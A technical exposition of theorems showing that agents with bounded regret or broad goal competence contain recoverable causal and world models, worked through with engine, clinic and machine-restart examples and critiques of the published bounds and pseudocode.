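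The questioner could be sure of finding this link only if R were about 0.02 or less. At R = 0.1, the questioner is still sure to find the original link, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, because even in the worst case the interval for a hot engine starts at 0.57, above the 0.35 where the interval for a cold one ends.

A link missing from the recovered model is weak relative to the stakes of the agent's own task, but it may still matter for another task. If a stopped pump costs a factory £1 million, a link that changes the daily probability of a stoppage by 0.05 changes the expected cost by £50,000 a day. A model recovered from an agent that earns 1 for a correct guess could leave out that link.

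### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, X and Y, and an agent choosing between two decisions. The probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the single arrow between X and Y were random. The agent took the better decision unless the worse one was within the regret bound, in which case it picked one of the two at random. The bound is a percentage of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. In the engine example this difference is 0.2 on an ordinary day, so R = 0.1 would be a bound of 50%.

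With a bound of 30%, the method found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for a random guess. The errors in the graph and in the probabilities appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret. In a few cases sampling error produced estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1, and Richens and Everitt replaced these results with random guesses.

This agent is much easier to learn from than the theorem's worst case, because its mistakes cancel out. In the engine example, it would guess "running" at every q below 0.643 and at half the values between 0.643 and 0.786. Together these make up 0.714 of all values of q, which matches the true switch point, so the questioner would recover 0.7 despite a regret of 0.1. The mistakes stop cancelling out mainly when the two decisions differ by less than R under the intervention of interest, since the range of uncertain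 answers then extends past q = 1. An agent that always guessed "running" in doubtful cases would produce an estimate of 0.64 however often the questioner asked. The simulation included no agent with a consistent bias like this, so the 90% is probably too optimistic for real systems.

Another problem with the printed algorithm is that it rules out an arrow from X to Y only if two estimated probabilities are exactly equal, which estimates from random samples almost never are. Implemented exactly as printed, it would nearly always return X → Y and be right about half the time. The experiment presumably allowed some tolerance that the paper doesn't state.

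### From a model back to a policy

Theorem 3 is the converse, and it extends an older result to approximate models. The older result showed that an exact causal model is enough for adapting to a known change. If every probability in the model is wrong by at most ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε while ε is small.

For example, by the earlier calculation in reverse, an agent that believes a hot engine stops the pump 64% of the time, when the true rate is 70%, will switch guesses at q = 0.78 instead of 0.714. Just before the switch, it guesses "running" although the pump stops 55% of the time, so its expected utility is about 0.09 below optimal.

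Theorem 3 also holds for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. A questioner who has recovered the engine's causal model from an agent that only guesses about pumps can use that model to decide whether to buy a better cooler. Preventing all overheating would reduce pump stops from 40% of days to 20%, so the cooler is worth buying if its daily cost is less than a fifth of the cost of a stop.

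Richens and Everitt conclude from the two theorems that the policy of an agent with bounded regret is informationally equivalent to an approximate causal model, meaning that either can be computed from the other. When the regret is zero, the equivalence is exact, apart from the exceptions that "almost all" allows. Otherwise "informationally equivalent" is somewhat too strong, because each conversion loses accuracy. A policy computed from the recovered model may have a larger regret than the original policy, particularly if the computed policy depends on a quantity like the engine's overheating rate, which came out anywhere between 12% and 65%.

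The theorems also limit what any training method can achieve. A trained policy is a function of its training data, so if a method guarantees low regret after every local intervention, the data must contain enough information to determine the causal model, at least approximately. The clinic's past records do not contain enough, because they fit both directions of causation equally well. No method can use those records alone to produce a policy with low regret after every change, unless it adds assumptions about how sleep and headaches are related. A little data from after a change can be enough. If headaches become rarer after the clinic treats bad sleep, the headache records alone show that sleep affects headaches.

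### Agents that cope with fewer changes

Theorems 1 and 2 both assume an agent that can cope with changes to every variable in its environment, which few real agents can do. Richens and Everitt expect, but do not prove, that an agent that copes with a narrower range of changes still reveals part of the causal model. The engine example shows what that part can look like when the agent has zero regret within its range.

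| Changes the agent copes with | What the questioner can learn |
|---|---|
| Fixing the engine's state, with no mixtures | Heat affects the pump. The pump stops more than half the time when the engine is hot and less than half when it is cold. |
| Fixing the engine's state, in any mixture | Heat affects the pump, and the engine overheats on 40% of days. The pump's two probabilities, a (hot) and b (cold), satisfy 0.6a + 0.4b = 0.5. |
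| Any change to the pump, in any mixture | The pump stops on 40% of days. Nothing about the engine. |
| All of these, in any mixture | The complete model |

In the second row, the questioner makes the engine overheat with probability q and otherwise keeps it cool. The agent switches guesses at q = 0.6. If the questioner leaves the engine alone instead of cooling it, the agent switches at q = 1/3. The engine must overheat equally often at both switches, so 1/3 + 2/3 × p = 0.6, where p is the probability that the engine overheats when left alone. This gives p = 0.4. The equation in the table doesn't determine the other two probabilities, because 0.8 and 0.05 satisfy it as well as the true values of 0.7 and 0.2.

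The direction of the arrow is therefore the easiest to learn, because it takes only two well-chosen changes. Learning the strength of the effect requires an agent that also copes with changes to the pump. The agent in the third row can handle any change to the pump without needing to know why pumps stop. Robustness to many changes of one kind is thus poor evidence that an agent knows the causes of what it predicts.

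### Decisions that change the environment

The 2024 theorems cover only decisions that affect the utility directly, rather than through changes to the environment. This fits classification, because labelling a photograph doesn't alter what is in it, but it excludes most of control and reinforcement learning, where agents act to change their environment.

A causal model is still enough in such tasks. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* proves that the best attainable reward over a finite number of steps remains a piecewise linear and convex function of the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states and shifts. Standard planning algorithms depend on this property, so planners can still use them when the shift is unknown.

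In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan answer, for agents with zero regret, the harder question of whether a causal model is also necessary. Their main idea is to block the route by which a decision affects the world. In their example, the agent's decision D affects a variable B, B may affect a variable A, and the agent earns 1 if D matches A. Fixing B stops D from influencing A, which makes the problem unmediated. The questioner can then find the agent's switch points, as in the pump example, and learn from them that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1, so B affects A.

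The general procedure otherwise follows the 2024 proof, working backwards from the utility and solving for one unknown at a time. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) outline why the procedure remains sound when decisions affect the environment.

However, fixing B cuts the connection from D to B, so it can't show how the decision affects B. The 2025 result assumes that the questioner already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and all their probabilities.

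The example of the operators who react to the agent's guess shows why some such assumption is useful. There the pump stopped with probability a after the guess "stopped" and b after the guess "running", and the switch point revealed only the sum a + b. Suppose the questioner knows that these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 when the engine is hot, and 0.4 and 0.2 when it is cold, but doesn't know how often it overheats. The switch point on ordinary days gives a sum of 0.92. The known sums are 1.4 for a hot engine and 0.6 for a cold one, so 1.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.92 and the engine overheats with probability p = 0.4. One switch point again determines one unknown, but only because the questioner knew the pump's reactions from another source. The extension thus shows that the policy can still reveal the rest of the causal model when the agent influences its environment, but not that it reveals the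 immediate effects of the agent's own decisions.

The workshop paper lists nine assumptions. Several carry over from 2024, such as a known utility function and a list of variables that includes all common causes. Two others exclude ordinary tasks:

- The decision must affect the utility directly, as well as through the environment. This rules out chess, where a move is worth only the position it leads to.
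- No single decision may be best for every fixed value of the variables that directly affect the utility. The paper's own opening example appears to break this rule. An agent runs a garden sprinkler, gains if the grass is wet and pays for using the sprinkler. If somebody fixes the grass as wet, or fixes it as dry, the sprinkler only costs water, so leaving it off is best either way.

The second problem arises whenever the payoff is the value of an outcome minus the cost of an action, a common way to specify a control task. The procedure as Ceriscioli and Mohan describe it fixes the variables that directly affect the utility, but the problem looks repairable. The questioner could fix the rain instead of the grass, because the questioner already knows how the sprinkler affects the grass, and running the sprinkler can be the best decision in dry weather.

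They support the result with proofs and hand-worked examples but no numerical experiments. They described an extension to agents with bounded regret as work in progress, so the 2025 result has no counterpart to Theorem 2. The procedure is also slow. For n variables with up to b values each, one part of its running time grows as n³b²ⁿ, so each additional two-valued variable roughly quadruples that part. A questioner who already knows the direct causes of some variables can supply them to reduce the work.

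Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the procedure to several agents in one environment. Suppose two agents cooperate and only the first copes with every shift. The questioner gives the second agent any fixed policy that depends on what it observes, treats its decision as another variable in the environment, and recovers the model from the first agent's choices. The questioner can then use the model to calculate the second agent's best policy. In their example, the second agent observes a variable that affects nothing relevant, so its best policy ignores that variable.

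For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan treat two consecutive time steps as a single decision problem. The later action is the decision, and the earlier action becomes an ordinary variable that follows a fixed policy. The questioner can then fix the earlier action and observe how the later decision changes. This recovers how actions affect the next state, and therefore the transition function. The questioner needs to know in advance only what an action changes within its own time step, which in many tasks is nothing. Two steps are not enough if the transition probabilities vary over time. In their example, irrigating a farm has a negligible effect on the soil in the rainy season, so a model recovered from two rainy days would be wrong for the dry season.

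The utility in this construction is the reward of the second step alone, so the procedure needs the action that maximizes that reward. The policy of an agent that plans ahead often doesn't provide this action, because the agent accepts a smaller reward now for a larger one later. The exception is the last step of a task, when there is no later reward.

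## The 2025 theorem on agents that achieve many goals

The theorems of Richens and Everitt exclude most tasks in which an agent acts step by step, and Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension covers only some of them. The theorems also keep the agent's utility fixed and change the environment. People who build robots and software assistants often face the reverse problem, where the environment keeps working the same way but users keep giving the agent new instructions that were not part of its training. In *General agents need world models*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and also circulated as *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues show what an agent must have learned if it can carry out such instructions.

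### A world with two states

Most of this section uses a small invented world in which a machine is either working or broken, and each day a technician either restarts it or waits.

| Machine today | Action | Chance that it works tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Restart | 0.3 |
| Broken | Wait | 0 |
| Working | Restart | 0.95 |
| Working | Wait | 0.95 |

The table is the transition function of this world. A technician whose only goal is to get the machine working will restart it whenever it is broken, and would do the same if restarts succeeded 90% of the time instead of 30%. Watching the technician pursue this goal would teach us that restarting works better than waiting, but not how well it works. To find the 30% figure, we need to see what the technician does under other goals.

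The theorem applies to worlds that share four features with this one. There are finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state. The transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so no mistake is permanent. The technician can get from "broken" to "working" by restarting, and from "working" to "broken" by waiting for the next breakdown.

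### Goals and agents

A goal in this setting consists of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies a set of states, actions or combinations of the two, and when the agent must reach one of them. That time must be either now, the next step, or eventually, meaning at any time from now on.

Sub-goals can be combined into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order. Sequences can be joined by "or", in which case the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In an example from the paper, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station. This goal is two sequences joined by "or", one for each order of the rooms. The goal depth N is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which is 3 here.

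These goals form a small part of linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what should happen over time, which researchers often use to specify tasks for robots and other agents. The full language can also express goals such as keeping something true forever. The theorem does not assume that the agent can achieve such goals, or reach a state at an exact moment, so its premise is weaker than if it covered the whole language.

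The proof depends heavily on how Richens and colleagues define sequential goals. Suppose the goal is to restart the broken machine eventually and have it working in the next step. Under their definition, the first restart of the broken machine decides whether the agent succeeds. If the agent could instead keep restarting the machine until it worked, it would be certain to reach the goal whether restarts succeeded 30% or 90% of the time, and nobody could infer the rate from its behaviour.

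The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action. Later work extends the result to random policies and hidden states. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72.

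An example in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows how a goal can make an agent's choice of action evidence about the world. The agent stands in the middle of a row of five positions and can move left or right. Each move has some chance of failing, which leaves the agent where it is. Moving outward from either end returns it to the middle.

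The goal is to reach either end and be back in the middle one step later. The agent can keep trying until it reaches an end, so its chance of success is the chance that the move back works. If the move back works 72% of the time from the left end and 80% of the time from the right end, the best policy is to go right. An agent that goes left has a failure rate of 0.1 on this goal. An observer who sees an optimal agent go right learns that the move back from the right end is at least as reliable as the move back from the left. The theorem's proof uses the same idea, except that its goals compare a probability with a scale that the questioner controls.

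### What the theorem states

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues covers any environment with the four features above and any deterministic agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth N or less, where δ is below 1. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability. The upper bound on the error of these estimates shrinks as N increases and as δ decreases.

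Requiring an agent to achieve every goal is demanding even in a tiny world. Two states and two actions give four state-action pairs, which form 16 possible sets. Combining each set with "now", "next" or "eventually" gives 48 sub-goals and more than 100,000 sequences of three, and joining these sequences with "or" gives vastly more goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is uniformly good at all of them. But the proof needs far fewer. Richens and colleagues point out that n goals are enough for each transition, where n is the number of times the goal makes the agent try that transition.

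Unlike the 2024 theorem, the 2025 theorem has no "almost all" qualifier. In the earlier example, no questioner could learn the firm's rent, because the firm's utility was fixed and rent happened to make no difference to the best price. In the 2025 setting, the questioner chooses the goals and can always choose one for which the unknown probability matters. Because the questioner sets the goals, nobody has to know or guess what the agent wants.

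Richens and colleagues compare the result with two older procedures. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a world model and a policy and infers the goal, or reward. The new procedure takes a policy and its goals and produces the world model. Other researchers had shown that an agent's reward can be fully determined only from its best policies in several environments. Richens and colleagues note that, similarly, the transition function can be fully determined only from the agent's policies for several goals.

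### The proof

Suppose a questioner wants to know the probability p that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the machine's world, this could be the probability that restarting a broken machine gets it working. The questioner picks a number of attempts n, and a second action b that differs from a. For each whole number k from 0 to n, the questioner then gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

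- take action a first, and then get the transition from s to s′ at most k times in n attempts;
- take action b first, and then get the transition more than k times in n attempts.

An attempt means taking action a in state s, and it succeeds if the next state is s′. The proof has five steps.

1. The first action commits the agent to one of the alternatives. An agent that starts with a can succeed only if the transition happens at most k times, and an agent that starts with b can succeed only if it happens more than k times. Without this condition the goal would be trivial, since the number of successes is always either at most k or more than k.
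2. The agent's best chance of success is then a matter of counting successes in n independent attempts. If X is that number, the best chance is P(X ≤ k) after starting with a, and P(X > k) after starting with b. These are the two tails of a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.
3. An agent with failure rate zero starts with whichever action has the larger tail. If it starts with a, then P(X ≤ k) is at least a half. If it starts with b, P(X > k) is at least a half.
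4. As k rises from 0 to n, the first tail grows and the second one shrinks. At some value, k*, the agent switches from b to a. This is the smallest number of successes that the agent's count is at least as likely as not to stay within, which makes it the median of the binomial distribution.
5. The median of a binomial distribution is never more than 1 away from its mean, np. Dividing the switch point by n therefore gives an estimate of p that is wrong by at most 1/n.

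The same steps work for an imperfect agent, with weaker inequalities in step 3. An agent that starts with a succeeds with probability at most P(X ≤ k), whatever it does afterwards. If its failure rate is δ, then P(X ≤ k) must be at least (1 − δ) × P(X > k). If it starts with b, P(X > k) must be at least (1 − δ) × P(X ≤ k). These inequalities keep the switch in a range around the median, though not necessarily exactly at it.

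In step 2, "at most k times in n attempts" is expressed as sequences of sub-goals joined by "or", one for each order of successes and failures with at most k successes. With two attempts and p = 0.3, a success followed by a failure has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and so does a failure followed by a success. The two sequences can't both happen, so their probabilities add, and exactly one success has probability 0.42. With 20 attempts there are about a million orders, and 60,460 of them contain at most six successes. Each sequence has one sub-goal for the first action and two for every attempt, one for getting to s and taking action a and one for then seeing the required outcome. The depth is therefore N = 2n + 1, which is 41 for 20 attempts.

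### Why returning to the starting state costs nothing

The agent has to return to s before each new attempt. If the return could fail, the agent's chance of success would depend on every transition along the way as well as on p, and the questioner would have to estimate many unknown probabilities from one switch point.

The proof removes this problem with two lemmas. The first is that some policy reaches s with probability 1 from any state. Since the agent can get from every state to every other, each state has an action with some chance of taking the agent one step closer to s. A policy that always picks such an action has some chance of reaching s within a fixed number of steps, and if it fails, the agent starts again from wherever it is, as often as necessary. In the machine example, a technician who has just got the machine working only has to wait for it to break. The chance that it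 is still running is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, after 100 days and about 0.004% after 200. Since "eventually" sets no deadline, the technician's chance of getting back to a broken machine is 1.

This shows that the agent can achieve the binomial probabilities. To prove that no policy does better, Richens and colleagues imagine an environment with one extra action, which takes the agent straight to s from any state. Adding an action can't lower the best attainable chance of success. In the imagined environment, the best policy is to take the required first action, go straight to s whenever the agent is somewhere else, and take action a there. The only uncertainty left is in the outcomes of the attempts, so the chance of success is exactly the binomial probability. The best policy in the real environment can't exceed that probability, and the patient policy from the first lemma matches it, so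 the speed of the return doesn't affect the agent's chances.

### Twenty attempts to restart a machine

Suppose n = 20, p = 0.3 and the technician has failure rate zero. The machine is working when the questioner arrives, and restarting a working machine has no effect, so the first action serves only as a signal. For various values of k, the questioner sets the goal of either restarting the machine today and then succeeding in at most k of the next 20 restarts of the broken machine, or waiting today and then succeeding in more than k of them.

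| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Technician's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.893 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | Wait |
| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | Restart |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | Restart |
| 8 | 0.887 | 0.113 | Restart |

The first action changes at k = 6, and 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. This equals p partly by luck, because a technician would also switch at 6 if p were any other number between about 0.279 and 0.328. The questioner learns that p lies in this range.

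Fewer attempts would give a wider range for p. With one attempt, the technician's choice between betting on a failure and betting on a success shows only whether p is below or above a half. With two attempts, the technician switches at k = 1, which means that p lies between 0.293 and 0.707. Each extra attempt adds a possible switch point, which divides the scale from 0 to 1 more finely. The theorem therefore needs agents that can handle goals with many steps, because an agent that is reliable only for short goals would give only a coarse estimate of p.

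Richens and colleagues also give the procedure as pseudocode in Algorithm 1, which tries the values of k in order, stops at the first one for which the agent starts with a, and estimates p as (k − ½) ÷ n. For the machine this gives 5.5 ÷ 20 = 0.275, which is outside the range consistent with the technician's switch. If p were 0.275, the chance of at most five successes would be 0.515, and the technician would already have switched at k = 5. The half comes from a step in the proof that approximates the binomial distribution with a smooth bell curve, without the usual correction for successes being whole numbers. The part of the proof that covers all values of n and δ uses k ÷ n, which gives 0.3.

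The pseudocode also starts at k = 1 instead of 0, so it would assign a probability of 0.025 to an impossible transition, such as a broken machine repairing itself while the technician waits. Both errors are easy to fix and become negligible as n grows.

To recover the whole transition function, the questioner repeats the procedure for every transition. The machine's world has four unknown probabilities, one for each row of its table. With 20 attempts, each probability has 21 possible switch points, and the questioner can find the right one in five questions by repeatedly halving the range, a shortcut that Richens and colleagues recommend. Twenty questions would be enough for the complete table. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment that satisfy the assumptions, and it uses only the agent's policy. A simpler variant, Algorithm 2, uses less complicated goals but gives a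 looser guarantee.

### Reading only the first action

All the information in the table above comes from the technician's first-day action under each goal. The questioner doesn't have to watch the technician work through the 20 restarts, which would take about five months on average in this world because the machine runs for 20 days between a successful restart and the next breakdown.

This works because the technician has to choose before seeing the result of any restart. The best first action depends on p, but the goal doesn't specify p. "Succeed in at most 6 of 20 restarts" means the same thing whether restarts usually work or hardly ever do. As with the descriptions of interventions in the 2024 theorem, the right answer to the same question depends on the world, so the information that determines it has to come from the agent. A technician who answers correctly for every k, in whichever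 world they work, must have a policy that varies with the success rate of restarts.

The agent's later actions matter to the argument only because the theorem assumes that the agent achieves its goals at close to the best possible rate, which requires it to follow through. Someone who always made the right choice on the first day and then forgot about the machine would have a failure rate of 1, so the theorem would not apply. The procedure would still recover the same p from that person's first actions as from a diligent technician's. The premise is therefore stronger than the procedure needs, since the procedure depends only on the agent's judgement about which alternative is more likely to succeed.

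The questioner also has to give the agent every goal from the same starting point, without the answer to one affecting the next. This is easy with a software agent, which can be reset or copied. It is harder with an animal or a person, and the questioner would have to assume that they had learned nothing from the earlier questions.

### What happens when mistakes are permanent or time matters

A world model is guaranteed to be recoverable from an agent's policy only under the theorem's assumptions about the environment and the goals, and most real tasks violate at least one of them.

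Suppose each restart of the broken machine has a 30% chance of getting it working, a 60% chance of leaving it broken, and a 10% chance of burning it out permanently. A technician now has a 13.5% chance of reaching the twentieth restart. The runs that get that far contain more successes than usual, because burning out always counts as a failure and removes the run from the comparison. The chance of finishing with at most six successes is now slightly smaller than the chance of finishing with more than six. The best first action therefore changes at k = 7 instead of 6, and a questioner who applied the formula would conclude that restarts work 35% of the time instead of the true 30%. Permanent failure is also possible for a robot that can fall down the stairs or an investor who can go bankrupt.

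A deadline also distorts the estimate of p. After a successful restart, the technician waits an average of 20 days for the next breakdown, while a failed restart takes only the day itself. If the technician had to finish within three months, runs with few successes would be much more likely to finish in time. The technician would therefore switch at a lower k, and the questioner would underestimate p unless they knew how often the machine breaks down and corrected for it.

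Cifuentes makes a related point about an extension of the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. In that case, an agent following the optimal policy for the test goals moves mostly at random, which is good enough only because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes writes that the extended result might be false if there were a penalty for taking time.

Neither problem shows that an agent in a less forgiving world could do without a world model. To choose well in the burn-out example, an agent would have to take account of the burn-out rate as well as the success rate. But it is harder for the questioner to recover these rates, because the single switch point now depends on several unknowns. The 2024 proof avoided the same obstacle by excluding decisions that change the environment.

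### What kind of model the policy yields

The transition function contains some causal information, because it gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes a given action, whatever the agent's reasons. But you usually can't tell from it which of two variables affects the other within a single step, as with sleep and headaches in the first section.

The engine and the pump from the earlier example can also be parts of a state that the agent sees every day. In this version, whatever the agent does today, the probability is 0.28 that tomorrow the engine is overheated and the pump is stopped, 0.12 that only the engine is overheated, 0.12 that only the pump is stopped, and 0.48 that neither has a problem. These are the same probabilities as before, and they fit equally well whether overheating stops the pump or a stopped pump overheats the engine.

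The chance of achieving a goal depends only on the transition function, so an agent that plans with these four numbers achieves every goal with the best possible probability without needing to know which account is true. Richens and colleagues make the same argument for any state that consists of two variables.

Suppose the agent must choose between the main pump, which runs on 60% of days, and a backup, which runs on 70%. The backup is the better choice. Then someone installs a cooler that keeps the engine from ever overheating. If overheating was stopping the main pump, that pump now runs on 80% of days and the agent should switch to it. If the stopped pump was making the engine overheat, the cooler doesn't help the pump, and the backup is still better. An agent that knows only the transition function has to guess, and a wrong guess lowers its expected utility by 0.1. The 2024 theorem establishes,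 for decisions of this kind, that an agent that chooses correctly after every such change must know the direction of causation.

The gap concerns changes that are not among the agent's actions. If the agent could fit the cooler itself, the effect on the pump would be part of the transition function, and the questioner could recover it by asking about goals that involve the cooler.

A model with shorter time steps can also contain causal links that a coarser one can't, because the transition function leaves out a link's direction only when cause and effect fall within the same step. Suppose an overheated engine stops the pump after ten minutes. If the state records both once a minute instead of once a day, overheating in one step raises the chance of a stopped pump several steps later, so the transition probabilities reflect the order of events.

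Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals does. They suggest that this may be part of a version of the causal hierarchy for agents, in which different abilities provably require different amounts of causal knowledge. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue many goals.

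One direction of the comparison follows from the 2024 theorems, because a policy that adapts to every change yields a causal model, and that model is enough to pursue any other goal over the same variables. The engine and pump example shows that the reverse is false.

"Strictly more" needs a qualification, because the 2024 theorem recovers only the ancestors of the utility. The clinic's doctor could adapt perfectly to every change and know nothing about how shoe size varies from patient to patient, since shoe size has no effect on the value of a sleeping pill. An agent that achieves every goal in an environment can't ignore any part of the state, since some goals will be about that part. If the state included shoe size, a questioner could recover the probabilities by setting a goal about patients' shoes. The agent that adapts knows more about how its variables affect each other, but it may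 know about fewer variables. Its knowledge includes everything the agent with many goals knows only if its utility depends, directly or indirectly, on every variable in the environment.

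## How accurate the recovered model must be

The 2025 theorem comes with a formula for the error in each recovered probability. The questioner estimates p as k* ÷ n, where k* is the agent's switch point, and the error is at most

√( p(1 − p) ÷ (n(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with n attempts has depth N = 2n + 1, so the bound in terms of goal depth is √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) ), the form Richens and colleagues use. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it requires an agent that can handle goals about four times as deep.

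### Deriving the bound

At k* − 1 the agent still bets on more than k* − 1 successes, which is the same as at least k* successes. At k* it bets on at most k* successes. Let X be the number of successes in n attempts. An agent with failure rate δ makes the first bet only if

P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X < k*), which rearranges to P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) ÷ (2 − δ).

The other bet gives the same lower bound for P(X ≤ k*). The bound is 1/2 when δ = 0, which makes k* the median, and 1/3 when δ = 0.5.

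The switch point therefore can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. To find out how far, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. For any random quantity, the chance of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1 ÷ (1 + t²). The number of successes has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). If k* is t standard deviations above the mean, then

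(1 − δ) ÷ (2 − δ) ≤ P(X ≥ k*) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + t²),

and so t² is at most 1 ÷ (1 − δ). The same argument, applied to the number of failures, limits how far k* can fall below the mean. Multiplying the largest t by the standard deviation and dividing by n gives the bound.

The questioner can't calculate the bound exactly, because it depends on the unknown p. The bound is largest when p is 0.5, so keeping the error to at most 0.05 for any p takes 100 attempts from an agent with a failure rate of 0, or 200 attempts (a goal depth of 401) from an agent with a failure rate of 0.5.

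When p is exactly 0 or 1, the error bound is zero. An agent with any failure rate below 1 never bets on something impossible, so the estimate is exact. But the questioner doesn't know it is exact, because a very small p can produce the same switch point as an impossible transition.

### How loose the bound is

For the machine whose restarts succeed 30% of the time, the bound is nearly three times the largest possible error. If X is the number of successes in 20 attempts and k* is the number at which the agent's choice switches, then an agent failure rate of 0.5 requires both P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) to be at least a third. P(X ≤ 4) is 0.238 and P(X ≥ 8) is 0.228, so k* can only be 5, 6 or 7. The estimate is therefore 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35, and its error is at most 0.05, compared with a bound of 0.145.

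| Failure rate δ | Possible switch points | Largest error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 7 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 9 | 0.15 | 0.324 |
| 0.99 | 2 to 11 | 0.25 | 1.02 |

The bound in the last row is larger than 1, so it rules out nothing. Yet even a technician guaranteed to succeed at least 1% as often as an optimal one would give an estimate between 0.10 and 0.55.

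Chebyshev's inequality is loose here because it has to hold for every distribution, including those that often produce extreme values. At a failure rate of 0.99, it allows the switch point to be up to 10 standard deviations from the mean. The binomial distribution is close to a bell curve, where only 1% of outcomes are more than 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Cifuentes uses a sharper inequality, in which the error depends on the failure rate only through a logarithm.

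Richens and colleagues also use the bell curve directly to work out the error for small δ and large n. The limit (1 − δ) ÷ (2 − δ) is then close to 1/2 − δ/4. Near the centre of a bell curve, the cumulative probability changes by about 0.4 per standard deviation, so the switch point can be about 0.63δ standard deviations from the median. Dividing by n gives an error of about 0.63δ × √(p(1 − p)/n). Another error of order 1/n remains because k* is a whole number and the median can differ slightly from the mean. The total error is of order δ/√n plus 1/n. For p = 0.3, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.001, a tenth of the general bound.

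The general bound therefore has the right dependence on n for an agent with a fixed failure rate above zero, but in these examples it is about two to ten times too large. For an optimal agent, the error falls as 1/n, faster than the bound. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/n + δ, using slightly different goals. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, their bound is tighter at 20 attempts, at 0.056 against 0.108. But its δ term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer, so at 2,000 attempts it is looser, at 0.027 against 0.011.

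### Why long goals expose small errors

The general bound implies that any failure rate below 1 gives an accurate model if n is large enough. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves long goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it often fails. This is less surprising given how hard it is to keep the failure rate below 1 on long goals.

Suppose the technician believes that restarts succeed 35% of the time, when the truth is 30%. On goals with 20 attempts, this technician switches at k = 7 instead of 6. At k = 6 they bet on more than six successes, which has a probability of 0.392, while the other bet has a probability of 0.608. Their failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.392/0.608 ≈ 0.36.

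With 200 restart attempts, the technician switches at 70 instead of 60. Just before 70, they choose a bet with a 7% chance of success over one with a 93% chance, a failure rate of about 0.92. With 2,000 attempts, the wrong bet has about a one in a million chance of success, and the right one is almost certain to succeed. A belief that is wrong by 0.05 therefore does little harm over 20 attempts but makes failure nearly certain on some goals with 2,000. Even to keep its failure rate at 0.5, an agent needs increasingly accurate beliefs as the goals get longer.

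### Rare transitions

As a transition's probability p approaches 0, the bound on the absolute error shrinks, but the error relative to p can become very large. An agent with limited goal depth may therefore not need to know about rare transitions, and Richens and colleagues expect such agents to have sparse models that cover mainly common transitions.

Suppose that restarting the broken machine trips a fuse 1% of the time, and the technician can reset the fuse the next day. To find this probability, the questioner asks about the number of tripped fuses in n restarts. An optimal technician bets on no tripped fuses as long as this has a chance of at least a half. The chance is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.505 for 68 restarts and 0.4998 for 69. With 68 restarts or fewer, the switch point is 0, exactly as it would be if the restarts never tripped the fuse. The 1% probability first affects the technician's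 choice at n = 69, a goal depth of 139. (The overview of the proof gives the median as p(n + 1) rounded down, which would put the threshold at 99. That formula is for the most likely number of successes, not the median.)

An imperfect technician can overlook the fuse for longer. With a failure rate of 0.5, the technician may keep betting that no fuse has tripped until the probability of that falls below a third, so the questioner can be sure of detecting the transition only with at least 110 restarts. With a failure rate of 0.9, the questioner needs at least 239 restarts.

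However, these thresholds apply only to the goals in the proof. The theorem assumes that the agent is good at every goal up to a given depth, and some goals not used in the proof detect rare transitions at much smaller depths. Suppose the questioner already knows that restarts succeed 30% of the time and gives the technician a goal that can be met in two ways. The technician can restart today and then have the next restart of the broken machine trip the fuse, which has probability 0.01, or wait today and then have the next k restarts of the broken machine all succeed, which has probability 0.3ᵏ. An optimal technician waits when k = 3, because 0.3³ = 0.027 is greater than 0.01, and restarts when k = 4, because 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 is less than 0.01.

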